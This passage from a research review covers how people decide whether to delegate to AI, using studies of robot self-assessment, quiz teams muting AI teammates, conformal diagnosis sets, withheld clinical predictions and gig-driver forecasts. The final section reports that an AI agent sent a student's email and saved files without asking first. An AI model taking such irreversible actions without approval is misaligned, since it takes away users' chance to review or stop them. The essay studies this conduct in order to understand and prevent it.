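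3. They compared the gains from trips scoring above zero with the losses from trips scoring below zero. If 90 trips scored 70 and 10 scored −110, the average gain would be 0.9 × 70 = 63 and the average loss 0.1 × 110 = 11, a ratio of 5.7.
4. They converted the ratio to a scale from −1 to 1 and divided the scale into five labels, from "very bad" to "very good".

The conversion formula printed in the paper reaches only half of that scale, so the exact rule behind the labels is uncertain.

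About half the participants saw statements computed in this way. The rest saw labels drawn at random, which mimicked a robot that could not assess its own ability. Separately, some participants had a robot that drove well and others had one that made random moves half the time. Participants did not know which version they had. For comparison, all participants also completed missions without any statement.

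Conlon and colleagues measured the division of control by subtracting the person's moves from the robot's and dividing by the total number of moves. If the robot makes 24 of 30 moves, the result is (24 − 6)/30 = 0.6. Participants gave the robot much more control when the label was "good" or "very good" than when it was "bad" or "very bad". Even with the two lower labels, they let it drive some of the way.

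Missions failed less often when participants saw computed statements than when they saw none. However, the statistical test covered successes, failures and abandoned missions together, and participants abandoned more missions when they saw a statement. Some of the avoided failures may therefore have been missions that participants abandoned, which still lost them 3 of their 5 points.

Trust ratings for the robot's capability and reliability were slightly higher with computed statements, but neither difference was significant (p = 0.06 and p = 0.25). How well the robot drove had a large effect on both ratings. As in the alpaca experiments, information affected people's behavior more than their reported trust.

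The most worrying result was that participants tended to follow the random labels whether or not they were accurate. They had few other clues at the outset and only a handful of missions to discover that the labels meant nothing. Conlon and colleagues did not test statistically how random labels affected mission outcomes, so the harm from following them is unknown.

A developer could use the same simulations to calculate a guaranteed lower bound on a trip's score. With 100 simulated trips, the probability that a new trip scores below the tenth-lowest is at most 10/101, or 9.9%. This holds only if the real trip is exchangeable with the simulated ones. In the experiment it often would not have been, because the simulations, as the paper describes them, assumed good driving even for the robots that moved at random half the time. A bound calculated from them would have looked rigorous but been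 far too optimistic.

*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes the wider framework behind the robot's statements. The framework has five indicators of competence, including the expected outcome, the quality of the planning method and the validity of the robot's model of the world. The paper works out only the first two in detail. It does not develop the check on the model, which would detect a simulator that no longer matches the robot.

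In *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023) describe a robot that continually compares what it observes with what its model predicts. When the two diverge, a quick statistical test triggers a new self-assessment. The robot generated these self-assessments during a simulated delivery task. A user could therefore be warned halfway through a job that the original forecast no longer applies, but only after handing the job over.

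### Belief in the AI and confidence in oneself

With language models, people often have no forecast and must rely on experience. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) studied how this experience affects delegation. Their 240 participants did ten rounds of each of three tasks: judging whether sentences were grammatical, planning a day's travel, and answering questions about pictures. Before each round, they chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer. They saw the AI's answer and the correct one only afterwards.

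The AI was a script that was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures, but participants didn't know these figures. After every round, they estimated the chance that the AI would get the next answer right and rated their confidence in their own ability, both from 0 to 100.

Belief in the AI raised delegation, and self-confidence lowered it. In a logistic regression containing both, with the ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the log-odds coefficients were 1.92 for belief and −1.54 for self-confidence. For someone equally likely to delegate or not, a rise of 0.3 in belief increases the probability of delegating from 50% to about 64%. The same rise in self-confidence reduces it from 50% to about 39%.

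Belief in the AI and self-confidence affected delegation much less sharply than they would if people always chose whichever they thought more likely to be right, themselves or the AI. Under that rule, a person would go from never delegating to always delegating as soon as belief exceeded self-confidence. Biswas and colleagues conclude that belief matters more, but the coefficients differ in size by only 0.38 and their standard errors are 0.32 and 0.34, so that ranking is uncertain.

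Participants also learned slowly. Biswas and colleagues compared them with an ideal learner who starts from the participant's own first estimate and weights it as a certain number of past cases. If the estimate is 60% and counts as four cases, one mistake by the AI should lower it to 2.4/5, or 48%. On average, participants adjusted their estimates in the right direction but only about half as far, which would leave them at 54% here. After ten rounds, many estimates would still have been noticeably wrong.

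Participants also carried beliefs over from one task to the next. A participant who ended one task with an estimate 10 points higher started the next with an estimate about 3 points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat this as a bias, arguing that a rational user would start afresh with an unrelated task. That standard seems too strict, because participants believed they were using one system and could reasonably think that if it did badly at one task, it might do badly at another. The inference was wrong in this experiment because the researchers had fixed each task's accuracy separately.

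A stated accuracy or bound for each kind of task might spare users this slow learning. A calibration set of 99 past tasks contains far more evidence than the ten rounds a participant saw. But the figure would help only if it changed what people believe, and those who discount their own observations may discount a stated rate too. The experiment did not give any group such a figure.

Gu (2026), in *Task-Aware Delegation Cues for LLM Agents*, proposes showing users how models perform on different types of task. The method uses a public collection of comparisons, in which people chose the better of two chatbot answers, to sort requests into 30 types. For each type, it calculates how often each model wins and how often people declare a tie. Users would see the type the system has assigned to their task, correct it if necessary, and see which model has the best record. When ties are common, the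 system treats the task as risky and may ask a clarifying question or have a second model check the work.

These cues provide much less than a guaranteed bound. A win rate shows which model people preferred, but both answers may have been poor, and a tie can mean that both were excellent. Gu found that knowing the type of task improves predictions of which model will win, but did not test the cues with users.

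### Experts who can silence an AI teammate

Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied people who were good at the task and cared about the result. The researchers ran two quiz tournaments in which 23 experienced players formed nine teams and drafted AI teammates from a pool of 16. The AIs used models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now well out of date.

In one part of the game, a reader gave clues from hard to easy, and any player, human or AI, could interrupt with an answer. A correct answer earned 10 points, while a wrong interruption lost 5 and shut the whole team out of the question. Before any question, teams could mute an AI, which stopped it from answering for the rest of the game. Teams that left an AI on were therefore choosing to let it give answers nobody had seen.

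In one game, an AI interrupted after a clue about a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat and answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the team immediately muted the AI.

AIs were wrong on 29.4% of their interruptions and people on 20.0%. An AI's interruption therefore earned about 0.706 × 10 − 0.294 × 5 = 5.6 points on average. Despite this positive average, a team could still have reason to mute an AI, because an interruption also takes the question away from a teammate who might have known the answer, and some AIs were much weaker on certain topics. Teams muted more after recent mistakes, and up to 30% more on difficult topics such as music and spatial reasoning.

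Gor and colleagues judged these decisions by estimating how many points each team would have scored if it had muted its AIs at other times. Eight of the nine teams did better than they would have by leaving their AIs on throughout. They got 79% of the gain available to someone who knew every question and answer in advance. The exception was a strong team that muted its AIs too readily. The estimates are imperfect because nobody can know whether a person would have answered a question that an AI got wrong first.

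Timing was the main weakness. Only 9% of mutes came at the ideal moment. 73% came too late, often after the AI had lost points, and 18% came too early, by about ten questions on average. Some lateness is unavoidable when a team has to see mistakes before it can learn from them. Teams might have decided earlier if they had been given a reliable failure rate for each AI on each topic at the start. Such a rate would suit the decision better than a bound on each answer, because a mute applies to all remaining questions.

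In the other part of the game, teams gave their own answer, saw two AI answers with confidence scores and explanations, and then settled on a final one. They adopted most of the good suggestions, and their accuracy rose from 42.8% on first answers to 81.7% on final answers. The confidence scores helped little. Players seldom cited them as a reason for changing an answer, and when they did, the new answer was right only 52.3% of the time. Scores from different AIs weren't comparable, so an answer scored at 93% by one AI could be less likely to be right than an answer scored at 87% by another.

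Muted AIs still gave advice in this part of the game, so a team could value an AI's knowledge but refuse to let it act alone. This is a good reason not to use willingness to take advice as a measure of willingness to delegate.

### Knowing one's own limits

A person who knows exactly how good an assistant is can still delegate the wrong tasks if they misjudge their own ability. In the lie detection experiment, for example, participants were right on about 35% of transcripts, barely better than guessing among three contestants. In the group whose AI was right 60% of the time, participants' confidence in their own guesses also averaged about 60%.

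These people thought the AI was no better than they were, so they saw nothing to gain by switching. Their actual accuracy in that group was about 37%. Following the AI on every transcript would have raised it by 23 points, to 60%, but they gained only about 10. Telling them the AI's accuracy did not help, because they had overestimated their own.

Bhattacharya and colleagues cite another experiment with a similar result, in which people were poor at telling truthful videos from deceptive ones and overestimated how well they did. Lie detection may be an extreme case, since people rarely find out whether they were right. Someone who writes reports every week has a better idea of how long a report takes. Biswas and colleagues gave feedback after every round and still found that self-confidence reduced delegation, but they do not report whether the confident participants were better at the tasks.

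Telling users their own record might therefore help as much as telling them the assistant's. For reports, users could see "you usually take 25 to 40 minutes" next to the forecast of how long correcting the assistant's draft would take. If both ranges came from past cases by the same method, users could compare them directly. This idea was not tested in any of these experiments.

### What a direct test would need

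None of these experiments showed people a guaranteed bound on what an assistant would do and then let them decide whether to delegate before it started. Conlon and colleagues gave participants forecasts and let them choose who would act, but the forecasts had no coverage guarantee and participants could take back control. Biswas and colleagues gave participants a clear choice in advance, but no forecast. Tatasciore and colleagues gave participants accurate reliability rates that varied by case, but participants saw the recommendation before deciding.

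In a test with reports, the assistant could draft all of them in advance so that the researchers know how long each draft takes to correct. The researchers would calibrate the intervals on separate reports and check coverage before recruiting participants. Participants would then see a brief and a forecast, and choose whether to write the report or correct the assistant's draft.

To measure whether participants chose well, researchers need to know how long the other option would have taken. If participants write only the reports they decide not to delegate, researchers never find out how long the delegated ones would have taken them. Researchers can fix this by overruling a random share of choices, perhaps one in five, and having participants do the opposite of what they chose. Participants would need to know about this rule, and their pay would still have to give them a reason to choose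 carefully.

Several groups would see the same forecasts with different information:

- the forecast alone
- the forecast and the assistant's overall record
- an interval of the same width for every report
- an interval whose width varies with the report
- the varying interval together with its 90% rate

Comparing the last two groups would isolate the effect of stating the rate, and comparing the two kinds of interval would isolate the effect of varying the width. Another group could see intervals labelled 90% that contain the true value much less often than that. The robot experiment suggests that people might follow these just as readily.

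The researchers should also work out beforehand the most that participants could gain. In the earlier example of easy and hard reports, knowing which ones are hard saves 4 minutes per report. If participants save half of that, and their average times have a standard deviation of 5 minutes, then by the usual rule each group would need about 16 × 5²/2² = 100 people for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the possible gain were as small as it was for the vehicle missions, even a much larger experiment would probably detect no difference, whether or not people understood the bounds.

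Finally, the analysis would have to check coverage among the reports that people actually delegate, since the misses may collect there.

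## Studies of professionals and of everyday use

Cresswell and colleagues found that paid online workers label images and text more accurately with conformal sets, but a mistake costs these workers a small bonus at most. A physician's mistake can harm a patient, and a driver who trusts a bad forecast can lose part of a day's earnings. People in such jobs also have information about their work that the AI lacks, so they have more reason to overrule it. Few studies have tested whether the laboratory findings hold for them, and most of those are small.

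### Cardiologists reading electrocardiograms

An electrocardiogram records the heart's electrical activity, and different conditions can produce similar recordings. *Conformal Prediction for ECG Interpretation* (Folgado, Famiglini and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 62 cardiologists received advice on how to read these recordings. One group saw a single suggested diagnosis and the other saw a set of possible diagnoses. The study also tested written explanations of the advice. *Research and Innovation in Healthcare* (Carreiro, 2024) describes what appears to be the same study, with cardiologists from several Portuguese institutions and explanations written by human experts.

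Cardiologists who saw sets made significantly more accurate diagnoses than those who saw single answers. The effect size was d = 0.53 on complex cases and d = 0.67 among cardiologists with less than ten years of experience. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.53 means the average cardiologist with sets outscored about 70% of those without them. Explanations improved accuracy further (d = 0.62), though according to Carreiro only on the more complex cases.

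These estimates are imprecise. With about 31 cardiologists per group, a d of 0.53 has a margin of error of roughly ±0.5. The larger benefit for less experienced cardiologists does fit the theory of forecast value, in which a signal is worth less to someone who already knows more.

The study was a Wizard-of-Oz study, in which participants use what looks like a working AI system while researchers control its output, so it didn't test a coverage guarantee, despite its title. The benefit of showing a set therefore depends partly on how often the researchers made the single answer wrong. A set also has more chances than a single answer to include the right diagnosis, and no group saw a list of fixed length for comparison. The cardiologists' better accuracy could have come from following good advice more often or from rejecting bad advice more often, so it doesn't show how their reliance changed.

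Lists of diagnoses don't always help professionals. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, compared several formats in which a language model can explain its diagnosis to radiologists. According to a summary of the experiment, *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, step-by-step reasoning led to the best diagnoses. Lists of alternative diagnoses, though a familiar format in medicine, made radiologists more likely to follow wrong suggestions. Those lists weren't calibrated, so conformal sets might do better.

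### How clinicians would use a set

Doctors often work from a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. Jessica Hullman says one reason for medical interest in conformal prediction is that the prediction sets it produces resemble these lists. Another is that the sets can help doctors rule critical conditions in or out.

Lu, Lemay and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Conformal Predictors for Applications in Medical Imaging*, interviewed four clinicians from one hospital system about uses of prediction sets such as ruling out a diagnosis. In stroke care, for example, doctors need to rule out bleeding before they give a drug that dissolves clots. Most strokes come from a blocked vessel and can be treated with the drug, but it would worsen a stroke caused by bleeding, so doctors order a scan first. A prediction set without "bleeding" would support giving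 the drug, provided that the sets almost never omit bleeding when it is present.

Emergency departments have a similar need. One clinician imagined an algorithm that picks out patients who almost certainly have nothing wrong, so that a doctor could discharge them without waiting for a radiologist. Lu and colleagues also suggest using sets to identify patients who need urgent care, by ruling in critical conditions.

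Marginal coverage, which is averaged over all cases, isn't enough for either purpose. Lu and colleagues tested several conformal methods on photographs of skin conditions, 13.7% of them malignant. If sets with 90% coverage missed only malignant cases, they would omit the right diagnosis for 73% of those cases. A hospital would need a separate threshold for dangerous conditions. This would also add those conditions to the sets of more patients who don't have them, so the sets would rule them out less often.

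Conformal sets may also contain conditions that a specialist would dismiss. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compares conformal sets with the labels that several experts gave the same images. The conformal sets reliably included the true class, but often also included unlikely ones. A doctor who took every entry seriously might order unnecessary tests.

The radiologist in the interviews wanted labels such as "highly confident" or "uncertain", not figures such as 83% or 87%. Labels are quicker to read, but whoever sets the cut-offs decides how much risk is acceptable. Labels would also hide how much data supports the rate, so the undersized calibration sets that Kladny and colleagues warn about would be harder to notice.

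The study involved four people discussing hypothetical tools, so it can suggest uses for prediction sets but can't show how well they would work. Two of the four thought an AI should sometimes hide its low-confidence predictions, and a much larger experiment has since tested this idea.

### An AI that withholds unreliable predictions

In *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 clinicians from nine US states written cases of acute respiratory failure drawn from hospital records. For each patient, the clinicians judged separately whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) were contributing, and chose treatments. They did three cases without AI and then six with it.

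The AI made three predictions for each of 45 patients, 135 in all, and 75% were right. The researchers picked out 28 unreliable predictions, which had an accuracy of 10%. The other 107 had an accuracy of 91%. One group of clinicians saw every prediction. The other group saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the 28 unreliable ones. Before continuing, this group had to confirm that they understood the message to mean the AI was giving no opinion either way.

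The table gives results for the 28 conditions with unreliable predictions.

| Outcome | No AI | All predictions shown | Unreliable ones withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| Correct treatment decision | 64% | 53% | 58% |
| Diagnosed when absent | 27% | 43% | 21% |
| Missed when present | 39% | 44% | 46% |

Wrong predictions clearly reduced diagnostic accuracy, and withholding them recovered most of the loss. Accuracy fell more among physician assistants and nurse practitioners (from 72% to 51%) than among physicians (from 65% to 59%), though the study was too small to test that difference. Where the AI was reliable, its predictions raised accuracy from 80% to about 85% in both groups.

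Withholding also changed the kind of mistake clinicians made. They missed 18% more of the diagnoses that were present than they did with no AI (46% against 39%), though this difference could be due to chance. They also missed 35% more of the treatments that patients needed, a statistically significant increase.

Jabbour and colleagues suggest several explanations, but the experiment can't distinguish between them. Some clinicians may have taken a withheld prediction to mean that the condition was absent, even though they had passed the check. The conditions with visible predictions may also have come to mind more easily. Clinicians rated cases as slightly harder when the AI withheld a prediction, so they may have reasoned differently about them.

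These results are close to a best case for withholding predictions, because the researchers used the true diagnoses to decide which ones to hide. A real system would have to rely on its own uncertainty estimates, so it would show more wrong predictions and hide more right ones. Clinicians might also decide differently with a real patient than in a 20-minute online survey that paid a $50 gift card.

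### What happens to the cases left to people

In this experiment, 91% of the displayed predictions were right. That figure doesn't cover the conditions for which predictions were withheld, where the outcome depends on the clinician. If a hospital automatically adopted every displayed prediction and left only the other conditions to clinicians, the AI would handle 107 of the 135 conditions, or 79%, with 91% accuracy.

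A developer who assumed that the clinicians would be as accurate when the AI withheld its prediction as they were without AI (66%) would predict an overall accuracy of 85.8%. The clinicians' actual accuracy in those cases was 64%, which gives 85.4% overall. The prediction is off by only 0.4 percentage points, but overall accuracy doesn't show how the types of mistakes changed. About half of the conditions for which the AI withheld its prediction were present. For every 100 of them, withholding led to roughly 3 or 4 more missed diagnoses and 3 fewer false ones than having no AI. If a missed diagnosis does five times as much harm as a false one, withholding did more harm in these cases than having no AI.

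Withholding the wrong predictions still worked better than showing them, with about one more missed diagnosis but about 11 fewer false ones per 100 conditions. But tests of a system that leaves hard cases to people should include how people handle those cases after the system passes them on.

A prediction set of {success, failure} gives a similar message to someone deciding whether to delegate a repair. It rules out neither outcome, but a user might read it as a warning of failure and do repairs themselves that the assistant would have done well. Jabbour and colleagues did not study delegation, so it is unclear how common this reading would be.

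Another option is to show all the advice and rate how far to trust it in each case. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of this approach. The 72 physicians in the trial worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the recommendations. The treatment group also saw the chatbot's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating and a coloured traffic light. Three other language models supplied the ratings.

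Qazi and colleagues found that this group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. The students choosing between uncrewed vehicles did not benefit from seeing confidence for each case. The physicians may have benefited more because half of the recommendations contained errors, so a low rating could give them good reason to change their answer. They saw the overall figure and the ratings together, so we can't tell from the trial which one helped.

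### Earnings forecasts for gig drivers

Chen, Sadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Missing Pieces*, studied people whose income depended on their decisions. They built a scheduling tool for gig drivers, who carry passengers or deliver food for platforms such as Uber and DoorDash. The tool recommended hours to work and forecast the earnings, using averages of what drivers in the same city had earned at those times in August 2023. Drivers had to choose their hours before anyone knew what those hours would pay, but this wasn't delegation because they still did the work themselves.

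Fifty-one drivers in four US cities began the study, and 33 completed seven days of use within two weeks. Chen and colleagues gave each driver one of four versions of the forecast. The forecast ranges ran from the 10th to the 90th percentile of past earnings, so they would contain about 80% of similar outcomes if conditions stayed the same. In the table, an asterisk marks a significant difference from the weekly average alone.

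| Version | Trust before use (1 to 5) | Daily reliance compared with first version |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly average | 3.34 | – |
| Daily averages | 3.63 | +27 points* |
| Weekly average and range | 4.18* | +18 points |
| Range, described as what "a driver" would earn "on average" | 3.37 | +27 points* |

As in the experiments with intervals around numerical advice, adding a range made people trust the forecast more at first. The more cautious wording removed that gain, but drivers who saw it kept using the tool more than drivers who saw only a weekly average. By the end, trust did not differ significantly between the versions.

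Chen and colleagues counted a driver as "relying" on the tool if they planned to use it at least as much the next day and then completed that day's survey. Dropping out therefore counted as not relying on it, and a driver could count as relying on the tool without following its schedule. Nobody worked without the tool for comparison, so the study can't show whether the tool raised anyone's earnings.

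Drivers reported that their earnings roughly matched the forecast on 49% of days, exceeded it on 23% and fell short on 28%. Reliance was about 21 percentage points higher after days when earnings matched or exceeded the forecast than after days when they fell short (p = 0.003), even at the same level of trust. Chen and colleagues attribute this to perceived accuracy, but they also counted forecasts that were far too low as accurate, so the result may mostly reflect disappointment. A bad day could also have made drivers less keen to plan another, whatever they thought of the tool.

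First impressions may matter too. Three of the seven drivers interviewed said that the first day or two affected how willing they were to follow the schedule for the rest of the study. In the surveys, drivers whose first day had matched or beaten the forecast reported more trust at the end than the other drivers did (3.85 against 3.36), but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.13).

### Seeing a bound miss

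Most disappointing days probably still fell inside the range, since earnings can be below average without being below the 10th percentile. Chen and colleagues did not separate these days from days when earnings fell outside the range, but their results suggest that people may judge a forecast by its central figure even when it comes with a range.

Users can also lose trust in a range that contains the actual outcome. Two drivers could hardly imagine anyone earning as little as the low end, and for one of them this was a major reason for losing trust. The ranges described all drivers in a city, so someone who regularly earned more than average might never come near the low end. Ranges with marginal coverage can have the same problem. Another driver, who made deliveries by bicycle, thought the tool didn't account for how he worked.

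Even a reliable bound is likely to miss fairly soon. If tasks are independent, a 90% interval has a 52% chance of missing at least once in seven tasks, and an 80% interval has a 79% chance. A user who gives up after the first miss would therefore abandon a sound 90% interval within seven tasks about half the time.

How much a single miss should lower a user's trust in a tool's intervals depends on how much the user trusted them before. Suppose the user thinks the tool's 90% intervals are equally likely to cover 90% of outcomes, as claimed, or only 60%. A miss is four times as likely if they cover only 60%, so after one miss the chance that the claim is true falls from 50% to 20%. If a large, recent calibration record had made the user 99% sure of the claim, the same miss would lower this only to 96%.

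A second miss in a week is better evidence of a problem. It happens about 15% of the time with sound 90% intervals and 84% of the time with intervals that cover only 60%. A tool could help by showing a running count of hits and misses, since people may remember an unpleasant surprise better than several successes.

The type of bound also affects how unpleasant the misses are. Some misses of a two-sided interval are welcome because the draft needed less work than forecast. Every miss of an upper limit, such as "at most 29 minutes", means that the task took too long. If users react as the drivers did, each of these misses may reduce trust more than a miss of a two-sided interval would.

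### When the agent acts without asking

People can also regret delegating a task that the assistant did well. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students complete five tasks with OpenClaw, an AI agent that can read and write files, run commands and send messages. After each task, the students rated the result, their trust in the agent and how much they wanted it to ask before acting, on a scale from 1 to 5.

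| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted it to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Draft and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The agent sent the email without showing it to the student first, and all 20 students mentioned this when asked what had been most confusing or risky. Most still thought the email was adequate or good. Eight students were also surprised that the agent had saved their schedule as a file. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction delegation regret, which is regret about what the agent did without approval rather than about an error in its work.

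The task was to draft and send an email, so the agent was arguably following instructions when it sent one. One student acknowledged telling it to send the message but still thought it should have waited for a final review. People may therefore want to approve a step before the agent takes it, even when they have already asked for that step.

Pochampally and colleagues suggest that the students objected because the email reached another person and nobody could take it back. Checking the assignment involved higher stakes, but the students could verify the agent's choice before submitting it. But the two tasks differed in several other ways, and every student did all five tasks in the same order. The email also had the lowest success rating, so some of the discomfort may have come from its content. All the students used the same agent, with no comparison group whose agent asked before acting.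 The researchers told the students to use the agent for every task, so the ratings show how they felt after delegating, but not which tasks they would have chosen to delegate.

A bound on output quality would not have addressed what bothered these students. If a log records only minutes of correction, an email that needs no changes counts as a complete success, even if the user didn't want to send it yet. A developer could instead predict the agent's actions, with a set such as {ask first, send}. But a coverage guarantee still allows some misses. If an agent sends an email without asking in 1% of tasks, a user who delegates 200 tasks should expect two such emails.

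A permission rule protects users from irreversible actions better than a forecast does. Software outside the agent can block every outgoing email until the user approves it. The user then delegates the drafting but treats the finished email as advice to read before deciding whether to send it. Fifteen of the 20 students asked for better previews and 13 for stronger confirmation prompts. Pochampally and colleagues warn that previews slow the agent down, and that users faced with complicated permission settings may allow or forbid everything. Even with such a rule, a bound on correction time would help the user decide whether a draft is worth waiting for.
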